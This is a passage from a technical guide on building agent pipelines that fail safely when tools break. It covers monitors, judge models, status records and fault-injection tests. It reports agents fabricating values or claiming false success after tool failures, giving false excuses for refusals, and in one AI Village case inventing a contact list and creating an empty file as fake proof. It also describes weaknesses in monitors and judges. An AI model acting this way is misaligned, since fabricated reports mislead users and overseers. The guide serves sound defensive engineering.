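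The overall increase is unlikely to be chance, but the numbers for each model are small. GPT-4o went from zero refusals to six, and Llama 3.3 70B from one to three. Nine of the 15 refusals concerned medical records, and the rest contracts, user profiles and staff records. None involved financial or operational tools, so the sales report is probably at low risk of refusal.

Some of these refusals are understandable, because medical records are confidential and the new prompt included an instruction not to share confidential information. The agent's explanation is still false, because the agent had already called the tool and the tool had failed.

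A developer who needs a privacy rule can make it specific. For the sales report, the prompt could forbid customer names in the email and require the agent to say so when a tool fails. Singh did not test such wording, but it leaves less room for the agent to apply the privacy rule to the wrong case.

### Training agents to recover

Most developers can only change the prompt, but a team that runs an open-weight model can also train it. A model that is good at completing tasks is not necessarily good at recognising when to stop. Liu and colleagues found that, across all 263 task pairs in AgentAbstain, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should decline. These pairs also cover problems such as missing details and conflicting evidence.

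Between generations, the Claude and Gemini models improved at declining tasks by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at finishing tasks but worse at declining them. Agents did no harm in another 17.8% of the tasks they should have declined, but never said they had stopped. A harness that requires a status line would at least detect these silent stops.

Training for recovery may not fix this, because the training may reward only success. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their method adds a step for errors:

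1. The model attempts a tool call.
2. If the call is wrong, a second model writes a realistic error message.
3. The first model makes several new attempts with that message in its prompt.
4. Training favours the attempts with the best scores.

On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-8B reached 46.75% accuracy with the method, compared with 42.75% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of runs that recovered after an error rose by 5.7 points.

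The score depends on the format, the choice of tool and its inputs, and the length of the response. An honest report of failure gets no points for correctness, because every training example has a correct call to make. This scoring makes sense for errors caused by the model's own mistakes, such as a wrong parameter. The researchers did not measure fabrication, so it is unknown whether the scoring makes agents more or less honest about a tool that stays broken.

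In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained four models to imitate more than 50,000 example runs, about 80% of which contained a tool failure. GPT-5 wrote what the agent does after each failure. In some examples the agent retries or switches tools, and in others it stops and explains the problem, for example after an access error that a retry can't fix. When an error occurs in use, the system also looks up the most similar of at least 55 stored failures and follows the recovery steps listed for it.

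The researchers report a "Catastrophic Success Rate", which is the share of failures after which the agent did not claim a false success. The name is confusing because a higher rate is better. The table instead shows the share of failures after which the agent did claim a false success.

| Model | Original | Original, with a critic | PALADIN without look-up | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 71% | 27% | 35% | 17% |
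| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43% | 13% | 31% | 5% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 40% | 19% | 27% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 28% | 43% | 19% |

The critic is a second model that checks for errors after each call and directs the agent to a list of prepared recovery steps. It works without training the agent, yet it led to fewer false successes than trained models that did not look up recovery steps. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit from a good list of recovery steps, such as the advice in a tool's error message.

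The absolute figures may be unreliable. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained models may have learned to score well with this particular grader. Llama 3.1 8B falsely claimed success after 82% of failures here but fabricated in only 25.9% of faulted runs in the study by Kaynar and colleagues, which suggests the tasks or definitions differ greatly.

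### Training agents to abstain

Rewarding only correct answers encourages an agent to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or a refusal earns 0. An agent with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by refusing. If a refusal earns *r* instead, guessing has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is greater than *r*.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tested such rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, which had to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When they trained the model from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of the questions, because refusing was an easy way to get a reward before it had learned to search well.

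Their own method sets the reward separately for each question. It first measures how often the model answers that question correctly (*p*), and then uses this formula:

reward for refusing = 1 − *p*^γ

The setting γ controls how strongly training encourages the model to try. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns a reward of about 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time, and about 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. Guessing earns more on average than refusing when the model's chance of being right is above roughly 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward for refusing if the model starts doing it too often.

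The next table shows results for models that had first learned to search from examples. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two columns.

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Set for each question (γ = 0.2) | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

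The adaptive reward gave about the same share of wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2, and four percentage points more correct ones. A fixed reward of 0.4 may still be better where a wrong answer does much more harm than a refusal.

The search tool worked throughout this experiment, so the model learned to refuse hard questions but did not learn to report broken tools. A question about a sales total is easy on most days but impossible to answer when the database is down, and a reward based on the question's past difficulty would not account for the outage. Sethi and colleagues suggest using their status line as a training target, which would reward honest reporting directly. The training would need to include plenty of working tools as well as broken ones, or the model could learn to write `FAILED` every time.

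## Checking answers against what the tools returned

A status line works only if the agent notices that something is wrong. The harness can also check the finished answer against its record of everything the tools returned. If the sales agent reports $51,870, and no tool returned that number or rows that add up to it, a few lines of code can detect this before the email goes out.

### How the Monitor works

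Kaynar and colleagues built a checker of this kind, called the Monitor. It combines ordinary code with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents they tested. Once a tool has returned an error, the second model reads the record of the run after every step. If it finds a known problem, such as repeated retries of a call that can't succeed, it adds an instruction to the agent's next turn, up to five times per run.

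When the agent submits a final answer, the Monitor applies four checks:

1. Is there a checkable value? If not, code asks the agent to restate its result.
2. Does the total match? If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows that the tools returned.
3. Are the stated values present? Code extracts the main values and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
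4. Does the answer address the question? The second model checks only this. Its instructions tell it never to reject an honest report that data was unavailable.

Recalculating has to come before the search for stated values. The correct sales total of $54,300 appears in none of the 120 rows, so the search alone would reject it. In the sales report, the checks would work like this:

| What the tools returned | Agent's answer | Result |
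|---|---|---|
| 120 orders | "Sales were strong yesterday." | The Monitor asks for a figure |
| 120 orders | "$53,400" | Objection: the orders add up to $54,300 |
| Access denied | "$51,870" | Objection: no tool returned this value |
| Payments of $52,900 | "Payments came to $52,900." | Objection: the manager asked for orders |
| 120 orders | "$54,300" | Accepted |
| 80 orders | "$35,900" | Accepted, although 40 orders are missing |

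The search for stated values is fairly lenient. An answer can pass if it contains one real figure and one invented figure, or if its figure is real but belongs to something else, such as last week's total.

A stricter design would tie every number to its source. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that the model attach an identifier to each figure it writes. The program that displays the answer then compares the figure with the stored value and marks it as verified only if they match. The developer sets the rules for rounding, units and words such as "about". These rules need care, because rounding to whole numbers would mark "6%" as verified when the stored growth rate is 5.7%. Solatorio proves how the protocol behaves but does not measure how many errors it prevents.

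### Results

Kaynar and colleagues repeated their 2,100 runs with the full Monitor and with a version they call code-only, which leaves out the fourth check.

| Version | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |
| Code-only Monitor | 13.4% | 54.7% | 31.9% |
| Full Monitor | 10.8% | 56.3% | 33.0% |

The full Monitor reduced fabrication for all four agents. It also raised the share of correct answers from 19% to 39% for the smaller Llama agent and from 33% to 55% for the larger one.

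Checking the final answer accounts for only part of these gains. The researchers describe the code-only version as lacking only the fourth check, so the second model probably still supervised each step. Advice from a stronger model during the task could explain much of the improvement in the Llama agents. A developer who installs only the final checks should expect a smaller benefit.

### Objecting instead of blocking

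An early version of the Monitor asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones; the other 33 were presumably of answers that stated no result. The model had to judge correctness without a reliable way to check it. Code can easily add up 120 amounts, for example, but a model that only reads them may find a correct total suspicious.

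In the final version, an agent whose answer is rejected receives a message about the problem and may revise and resubmit the answer once. If the rejection was mistaken, the agent can submit the same total again, whereas a block would have lost a correct answer.

A crude blocking rule can work badly. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* describes a monitor with a rule that withheld any answer containing a number no tool had returned. The rule blocked 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. Without the monitor, the model had gone wrong on only 24% of those tasks, compared with 56% of all tasks, so blocking answers at random would have worked better. The rule often reacted to list numbering or parts of a date. A rough text match determined which answers counted as right or wrong, but in a stricter recount the monitor's blocks as a whole were also no better than random.

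That rule was also much stricter than the Monitor's, which objects only if none of the main values appears. Nobody has tested the same check both as a block and as an objection, so the case for objecting is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

Part of the benefit may come from making the agent look again. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 maths problems and secretly replaced one tool result in each with a plausible wrong one. Without a check, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 72.4% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 81.5%. When the harness always prompted them to check their work before finishing, both reached 100%. When checking was an optional tool, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, and the agents used the tool in only 26 of 109 trials.

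Those problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and a repeated call returned the right value, so this recovery won't carry over to a database that keeps returning 80 orders. But the result is a good reason for the harness to run its checks every time instead of offering them to the agent. The mandatory check also did little harm when the tools worked. Each model wrongly doubted a correct result in one of 31 trials, and neither lost accuracy.

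An agent that rejects bad tool output can reach a correct answer only if it has another way to find one. *Don't Blindly Trust It* reports that rejecting bad output helps only as much as the agent's fallback allows. Every task in Kaynar's experiment had a second route to the answer. If the order database is the only source, the best an agent can do after rejecting its output is report that it couldn't get an answer.

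### Why incomplete data still gets through

When tools returned partial data, the full Monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code-only version did not reduce it (40.7%). The Monitor activates after an error, and a cut-off result contains no error, so it did not activate in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Even if it had, recalculating would often not have helped, because a total based on incomplete rows matches the rows the agent received.

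The published percentages imply that the fabrication rate after the other eight faults fell by about half, from 13.5% to 7%. Partial data was the fault in only 15% of runs but accounted for about 104 of the 227 remaining fabrications.

An independent row count, like the one in the completeness check on payloads, would catch these cases. For the sales report, the final check could look like this:

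```
function check_answer(answer, rows, expected_count):
    if answer.status is FAILED:
        return ACCEPT
    if length(rows) != expected_count:
        return OBJECT("The order data is incomplete. Use an
          approved source or report that no total is available.")
    if answer.total != sum(rows.amount):
        return OBJECT("The total does not match the orders.
          Recalculate it from the order data.")
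    return ACCEPT
```

If the function should receive 120 rows but gets only 80, it returns an error before calculating the sum. Kaynar and colleagues did not test a count check, so its effect on the fabrications that remained in their study is unknown.

A log of tool calls can supply part of the information needed to check an answer. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a harness that writes a signed receipt for every call, with the tool's name, the number of results and a fingerprint of the output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. In a test with 1,800 prepared answers, the system caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened, 87.6% of misstated counts and 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing. It added less than 15 milliseconds per answer.

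If the sales agent wrote "the 120 orders came to $35,900", the receipt would show that the tool had returned only 80 orders. But an answer that gave only the $35,900 would pass the check, because the receipt doesn't record how many rows the tool should have returned.

### Errors in copying good data

Rows can also disappear after a tool has returned them all. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang studied a travel assistant in commercial use that rewrote lists of real flights for users. In 11% to 13% of table cells, the rewritten value did not match the original. Some of these changes, such as abbreviated names, may have been harmless, but others were wrong times or missing rows. Forcing the model to follow a schema did not lower the average mismatch rate.

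The problem grows quickly with the size of the table. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, asked the same question about the first 5 to 100 rows of the same flight lists. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of rows and every field matched. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83% right with 5 rows and 6% with 100. In one conversation, the model copied only 55 of 74 flights. When it was then asked for the afternoon flights, it worked from that shortened list and returned 45 instead of 11.

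Hoang examined 99 failed answers, and in 96 of them almost every value in the rows was right but the set of rows was wrong. Searching the tool output for each stated value would therefore have missed these errors. Larger models handled longer tables better, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 67% right with 100 rows. Newer models probably do better, though Hoang did not test them.

In the sales report, this could happen between steps 1 and 2. If the first agent writes out all 120 orders for the second, it may leave some out even though the database worked. The harness can avoid this by saving the rows as they arrive from the tool and passing them directly to step 2, where code adds them up.

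Hoang tested a similar design, in which the model chose the filters while code selected the rows and sent them straight to the user's screen. Over 24 conversations, this design got 92.3% of answers right, compared with 45.7% when the model copied the rows. Most of the remaining errors came from the model choosing the wrong filters. Hoang works for the company that runs the assistant, and the data covers only flights, but avoiding copying should help with any long table.

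### Why a second model is a weak judge

Code can't check every answer, so a developer may ask a second model to compare the answer with the tool output. General-purpose models do this only moderately well. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on answers that contradict, go beyond or leave out what a tool returned. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 scored about 55 on contradictions and between 38 and 58 on omissions.

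A small model with 2 billion parameters scored 93 on both after training on similar examples. The researchers had deliberately inserted errors into most of those examples, and the test had the same kinds of errors, so the model would probably do worse on a new pipeline.

Judges do even worse at detecting false claims of success, like the non-existent refunds in the customer-service conversations. Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts on a sample of those conversations and measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

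The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. They rated conversations with confident closing messages as more successful, whatever had happened. They also tended to treat an honest admission of failure as more suspicious than a false claim of success. In a pipeline, such a judge could penalise the agent for reporting that the database was down.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. The two were tested on different mixes of conversations. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's conversations contained a false claim, compared with about 45% of the judge's. On the classifier's mix, the judge would still find only about 13% of the false claims while flagging 8% of conversations, so the different mixes don't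 explain the gap.

Half of the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It can still help a person decide which conversations to read first. For a claim such as "I sent the report", the harness should check the mail server's record instead of judging the wording. The five judges, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current models, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

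### What the checks cost

The full Monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agents took about 11 steps. The extra calls went to a stronger model than the agents used, so they could easily cost more than the run. Most of the extra calls came from supervising each step, and the final checks need at most one model call. Code checks are almost free, and the monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* took about 7 millionths of a second per run.

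The Monitor's other drawback is fewer correct answers. It cut Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate from 19.0% to 12.1% of runs, but correct answers fell from 62.9% to 57.2%. That is worthwhile if a wrong sales total does ten times as much damage as a missing one, but not if the two do equal damage, because the share of runs without a correct answer rises from 37.1% to 42.8%.

Some of the lost answers came from the recalculation, which mishandled tasks that asked for a derived value such as a converted total. If the manager wanted sales in euros, code that summed the dollar amounts would flag a correct answer as wrong. A general-purpose checker has to infer the calculation from each task and can get it wrong. In a pipeline that produces the same report every morning, the developer can write the exact formula once and test it on data from past days.

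For the sales report, the code checks are clearly worth having, but step-by-step supervision probably isn't, because the task has only three steps. Supervision makes more sense for an agent that searches many sources, where a stronger model can point out a route the agent has missed.

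## Keeping a bad value from spreading through the pipeline

No check catches every invented value, and a value that gets past one step becomes an input to the next. A bad value spreads while everything seems to work, unlike an outage that spreads through repeated calls.

Suppose the order query returns no rows and the agent in step 2 invents a total, passing on only the sentence "Yesterday's sales came to $51,870." The agent in step 3 can't see the empty result, and the sentence looks the same as on any other day. It compares the figure with Thursday's $54,000 and emails the manager that sales fell by 4%. The arithmetic is right, and a check that compares the email with step 3's inputs would accept it, because $51,870 is one of them. On Monday a weekly report takes the figure from the archive, and a purchasing agent orders less stock as a result.

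*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that LLM agents typically accept flawed input from another agent as valid. In its hypothetical example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a sales chart as 105,000. A second agent then orders materials, a third reorganises the factory and a fourth books trucks, each doing its own job correctly.

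*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

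### A simple model

Suppose each of *n* steps lets in an unflagged bad value with probability *f*, and a check catches each bad value with probability *c*. The chance that at least one survives is:

1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

With *f* = 2%, this gives:

| Steps | No checks | Checks that catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 30 | 45% | 11% |

Having code do steps 1 and 2 of the sales report lowers the risk, because it leaves only one step that can invent anything.

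The formula gives the same result whether the checks run after every step or all at the end. The reason to check early is that by the time a late check runs, an email or a payment may have gone out, and the original tool output may no longer be available for comparison.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful if several steps use the same model, because their errors will tend to occur in the same runs. For a given *f*, this lowers the share of affected runs. If all ten steps fail together or not at all, the share is 2% instead of 18%. The greater danger is that a check using the same model as the agent will miss the same mistakes. If this lowers *c* from 80% to 40%, the risk over ten steps rises from 4% to 11%.

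*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

This also weakens majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The study used exam questions, not tool failures, but its results are a good reason to check a total with code instead of asking more models.

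Finally, the formula leaves out correction by later agents. If each later step corrected a fifth of the bad values it received, the risk over ten steps without checks would fall from 18% to about 9%. How often agents correct bad values depends heavily on what other information they have.

### Where later agents correct errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored them against reference facts, with help from a judge model.

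In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last, where 0 is best. The table shows what happened to claims from one agent to the next.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
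| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Correction was therefore much more common than amplification, but factual accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because agents also removed or spoiled true claims.

The models' order explains some of the improvement. The published averages show that the main runs always used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third, so a later position also meant a different model. When the researchers changed the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it ran last, compared with 0.42 when it ran first. Later agents seem to help, but less than the main result suggests.

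These agents had no tools, and they could correct one another because their training data included a good deal about DNA and the Roman Empire. Yesterday's sales aren't in any model's training data, so the agent in step 3 has no information it could use to correct $51,870.

Agents also coped fairly well when only one of them received bad information. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in six kinds of workflow, including chains, debates and votes. The agents used three Qwen models to answer questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. When the error was in one agent's input, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error was in the input shared by all the agents, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

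In the sales report, three agents adding up the same 80 orders would therefore offer little protection. They would probably all get $35,900, and their agreement would make the figure look more reliable than it is.

The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received one. The loss also depended on the type of workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages freely, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

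### Where errors spread

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six agent frameworks by putting an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on it, even in some workflows that included a reviewer.

In both LangGraph and CrewAI, a false claim that started with the supervising agent reached all the agents. One that started with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Checks are therefore most valuable on output that many other agents read.

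Errors that arrived as ordinary messages spread much less. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim into a message, it rarely affected the final output, although it did in 46.7% of runs for one combination of framework and task. Agents probably give more weight to instructions than to messages, so developers should keep unverified data out of an agent's instructions.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of contagion. If *sᵢ* is the chance that agent *i* currently relies on the error, its chance in the next round is:

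(1 − δ)*sᵢ* + (1 − *sᵢ*) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*sⱼ*)]

The product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. β is the chance that a message from an agent with the error passes it on, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. In the four layouts the researchers fitted, β ranged from 37% in a mesh to 92% in a chain, and δ was never above 2.5%, so agents hardly ever dropped the error once they had adopted it. With β = 92%, an error in step 1 of the sales report would reach step 3 in a single pass 85% of the time (0.92²).

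The study also includes a warning rule that predicts early growth if β × ρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius of the network, ρ, depends on how strongly the agents feed back into one another. In a one-way pipeline ρ is zero, so the rule gives no warning even though the error can still reach the last step.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. The error had been present for an average of 1.0 rounds when the intervention came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. The number of rounds rises with delay almost by definition, so this result shows that there is more to clean up when a correction comes late, but not that agents resist it more. The contact list in AI Village is better evidence of resistance, though it is only one case.

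### One wrong input within a single run

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram tested how often an agent recovers from a single wrong input. A program intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. In that case, the agent received Manchester's weather and continued. Seven models did the same tasks with and without the replacement, giving 1,085 pairs of runs.

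| | Wrong without the change | Wrong with the change |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Pairs where the changed run's tool calls all passed validation | 26.3% | 71.0% |

The 22-point increase over all pairs is a sound estimate of the effect (95% confidence interval 18 to 26). The second row is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because it selects runs by what happened after the change. But it does show that these agents rarely recovered. Of the 277 tasks in that row that they got right without the change, they got 186 (67%) wrong with it. It was rare for an agent to notice that the result was for the wrong city and repeat the call.

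The models are well behind current ones, and the harness did not show them the tools' parameters, which partly explains why the error rate was high even without the change. The experiment also covers a single agent rather than a handoff between agents, but a later agent that receives only "It is 14 degrees" has even less chance of noticing the wrong city.

Gurram withdrew several claims made in earlier versions of the study, including that an error had a probability of about 0.62 of spreading and that an agent's ability to reject a bad input was unrelated to its ability to recover from one. Both claims relied on dividing each run into stages, which the scoring code turned out not to measure. A run could reach the second stage only if a tool call had failed or a crude text match had marked the answer wrong, so errors seemed to spread from that stage in every case. Most of the apparent rejections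 of bad inputs were cases where the agent made no tool call.

The old scoring also compared answers with descriptions of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", that did not contain the correct values. On the same 1,085 pairs, a panel of three judge models using these descriptions found an increase of 2.5 points instead of 22. A developer who relies on such a judge could conclude that bad values do not spread.

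Invented tool results also made some models look robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to reject 95% of the bad inputs, but it had run almost no tools and made up results in about half of its runs. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an invented tool result ranged from 0% to 42.5%. Much of this invention came from the harness, which accepted results for tool calls it had not run. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format.

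### Finding the step that caused the error

When a report is wrong, the step with the most visible problem may only have passed on an error from an earlier step. Yu and colleagues built a method called REPA to distinguish errors a step introduces from errors it receives. REPA compares runs with and without a planted error and estimates how much of the error reaches each agent's input and how much of that reaches its output. It then combines these estimates along the workflow. For example, if each of three agents in a chain passed on 80% of an error, the chain would pass on about half (0.8³ = 51%). REPA uses matrices instead of single numbers because one type of error can turn into another.

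REPA's predictions of which conditions would be most affected had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.47 for a direct estimate from the planted error to the final answer. When the researchers disabled one agent, REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that picked the agent whose output had changed most.

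The team also built ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions in ten areas. The correlation on this benchmark ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, but the predicted size of the effect was sometimes far off. REPA is therefore better for deciding where to put a check than for estimating how many reports will be wrong. It adds little in a three-step pipeline, where a log of each step's inputs and outputs would be enough to find the source of a bad value.

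### Blocking a bad value

Xie and colleagues also tested a program that sits between agents and stops false claims. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that match the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender for a rewrite. Depending on the setting, it checks uncertain claims against a knowledge base or forwards them with a warning.

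On average, 88% to 93% of runs with this program ended in a usable result without the planted error, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. The program's lowest rate for any combination of framework and setting was 58%. It used 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens per successful run as self-review. Most of the planted claims used official or urgent wording, so they were probably harder to stop than ordinary mistakes.

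The researchers then removed one part of the program at a time:

| Version | Runs without the error in the final output | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| No screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| No blocking | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No protection | 2.2% | 7,365 |

A version that detected false claims without blocking them was almost useless and cost nearly five times as much as no protection. Dip and colleagues likewise found that withholding a faulty value works far better than attaching a warning.

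This design could let an unconfirmed total into the sales report. If the program cannot verify a claim, it forwards the claim with a warning, and the only source that could confirm yesterday's total may be the database that has just failed. A pipeline should block an unconfirmed value that the next step depends on.

### Passing status and source with every value

The harness can keep a bad value from spreading by applying a few rules between steps. Reid and colleagues recommend similar measures in their 2026 guide, but no experiment has measured how much such measures reduce invented data.

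First, steps should exchange records instead of sentences. The record for a correct total might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "orders_total",
  "status": "OK",
  "value": 54300.00,
  "made_by": "add_amounts",
  "source_calls": ["call_1"],
  "rows": "120 of 120",
  "data_for": "2026-12-04"
}
```

The harness should fill in each value's status and source from its own log, because an agent that has invented a value may also mark it `OK`. Three statuses are enough for most pipelines: `OK`, `SUBSTITUTE` for a labelled fallback value, and `FAILED`. A calculated value takes the worst status among its inputs, so a total based on substitute data cannot be marked `OK`.

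### Refusing to start a step

The developer marks each input of a step as required or optional, and lists the statuses that the step accepts for required inputs. The email could accept `OK` and `SUBSTITUTE`, while a bonus payment might accept only `OK`. The harness then applies these rules before it runs the step:

```
function check_required(step, inputs):
    for name in step.required:
        if inputs[name].status not in step.accepts:
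            stop the step as FAILED and pass on the reason

function start_step(step, inputs):
    check_required(step, inputs)
    for name in step.optional:
        if inputs[name].status is FAILED:
            remove name from the task and note that it is missing
    save_checkpoint(step, inputs)
    if step.irreversible:
        wait until the hold ends
        check_required(step, inputs)
    return run(step, inputs)
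```

If the order query times out, the harness marks the orders as `FAILED` and does not start step 2. No agent has to produce a total without data, so none can invent $51,870. The harness then sends the manager a fixed message: "No total today: the order database did not respond."

Reid and colleagues give a similar example with a travel assistant. A free-text request for a flight to Sydney leaves out the departure airport, and the booking agent assumes the wrong one. With a structured form, the empty field stops the booking until the assistant asks for the airport.

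When an optional input is missing, the harness also has to remove from the prompt any request that depends on it. If last year's figure is missing but the prompt still includes an instruction to compare against it, the agent may invent a number.

These rules work only on detected failures. If 80 orders pass every check, the harness labels their total `OK`, which gives later steps even less reason to check it.

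### Holding irreversible actions

Even after the harness has confirmed every required input, a delay before an irreversible action gives people time to find problems. If the company pays bonuses a day after the sales report, an engineer may discover in the meantime that 40 orders never reached the database. The engineer then changes the total to `FAILED`, and the second call to `check_required` stops the payment.

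For some actions, a person should also approve the release. Reid and colleagues warn that people who get a constant stream of requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and limiting how many requests each reviewer receives. With 200 shops, a manager who has to approve every report will soon stop reading them, but could probably read the five with a substitute total carefully.

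The approval request should also show the reviewer the source of the data, the row count and any substitute values. If it says only "approve the bonus based on sales of $51,870", a person can no more check the figure than an agent can.

### Rerunning from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a step's inputs and the run's state, saved before the step starts. If the database recovers at 07:00, the harness can fetch the orders and continue without repeating earlier work.

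Checkpoints also help when someone discovers a bad value later. Because each record lists its sources, the harness can find every value calculated from the bad one, mark them all as `FAILED`, and rerun the steps that used them. In the example, those steps would include the weekly report and the purchasing agent's order.

The rerun should start from a checkpoint saved before the bad value appeared. Correcting the agent in the same conversation leaves the old value in its prompt, and the agent may use it again. The harness should also remove the value from shared files and from any memory that agents keep between runs.

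If the manager has already received an email with the wrong total, a rerun cannot take it back, so the pipeline has to send a correction. The correction needs a new idempotency key, or the mail service will ignore it as a repeat of the first email.

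## Testing whether the pipeline fails closed

Validators, circuit breakers and holds act only when a tool fails, so a broken safeguard can go unnoticed for months. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use. The same is true of tool failures. Developers can instead use fault injection, deliberately making tools fail in a controlled way and recording what the pipeline does.

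### The test procedure

1. List every tool and input. Mark each input as required or optional, and write down its approved fallbacks.
2. Collect cases with known answers. For the sales report, these are past days with a total that the accounts department has confirmed.
3. Run every case without a fault.
4. Make one chosen call fail in one way, for example with a timeout or with a third of the rows missing.
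5. Run each fault once as a transient fault, which clears after the first call, and once as a persistent one.
6. Run each persistent fault with an approved fallback working, and again with every fallback broken.
7. Check the log to confirm that the fault reached the pipeline, then grade the result.

The test requires a correct total when there is no fault or when the pipeline has a way around the fault. A pipeline that reported "no total today" every morning would therefore fail, even though it would never invent data.

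The runs without faults also help separate ordinary mistakes from the effects of a fault. In *SSCBench*, an agent has to solve a task with working tools before it gets the same task with a fault. A developer who filters cases this way should still report how many the pipeline failed without a fault.

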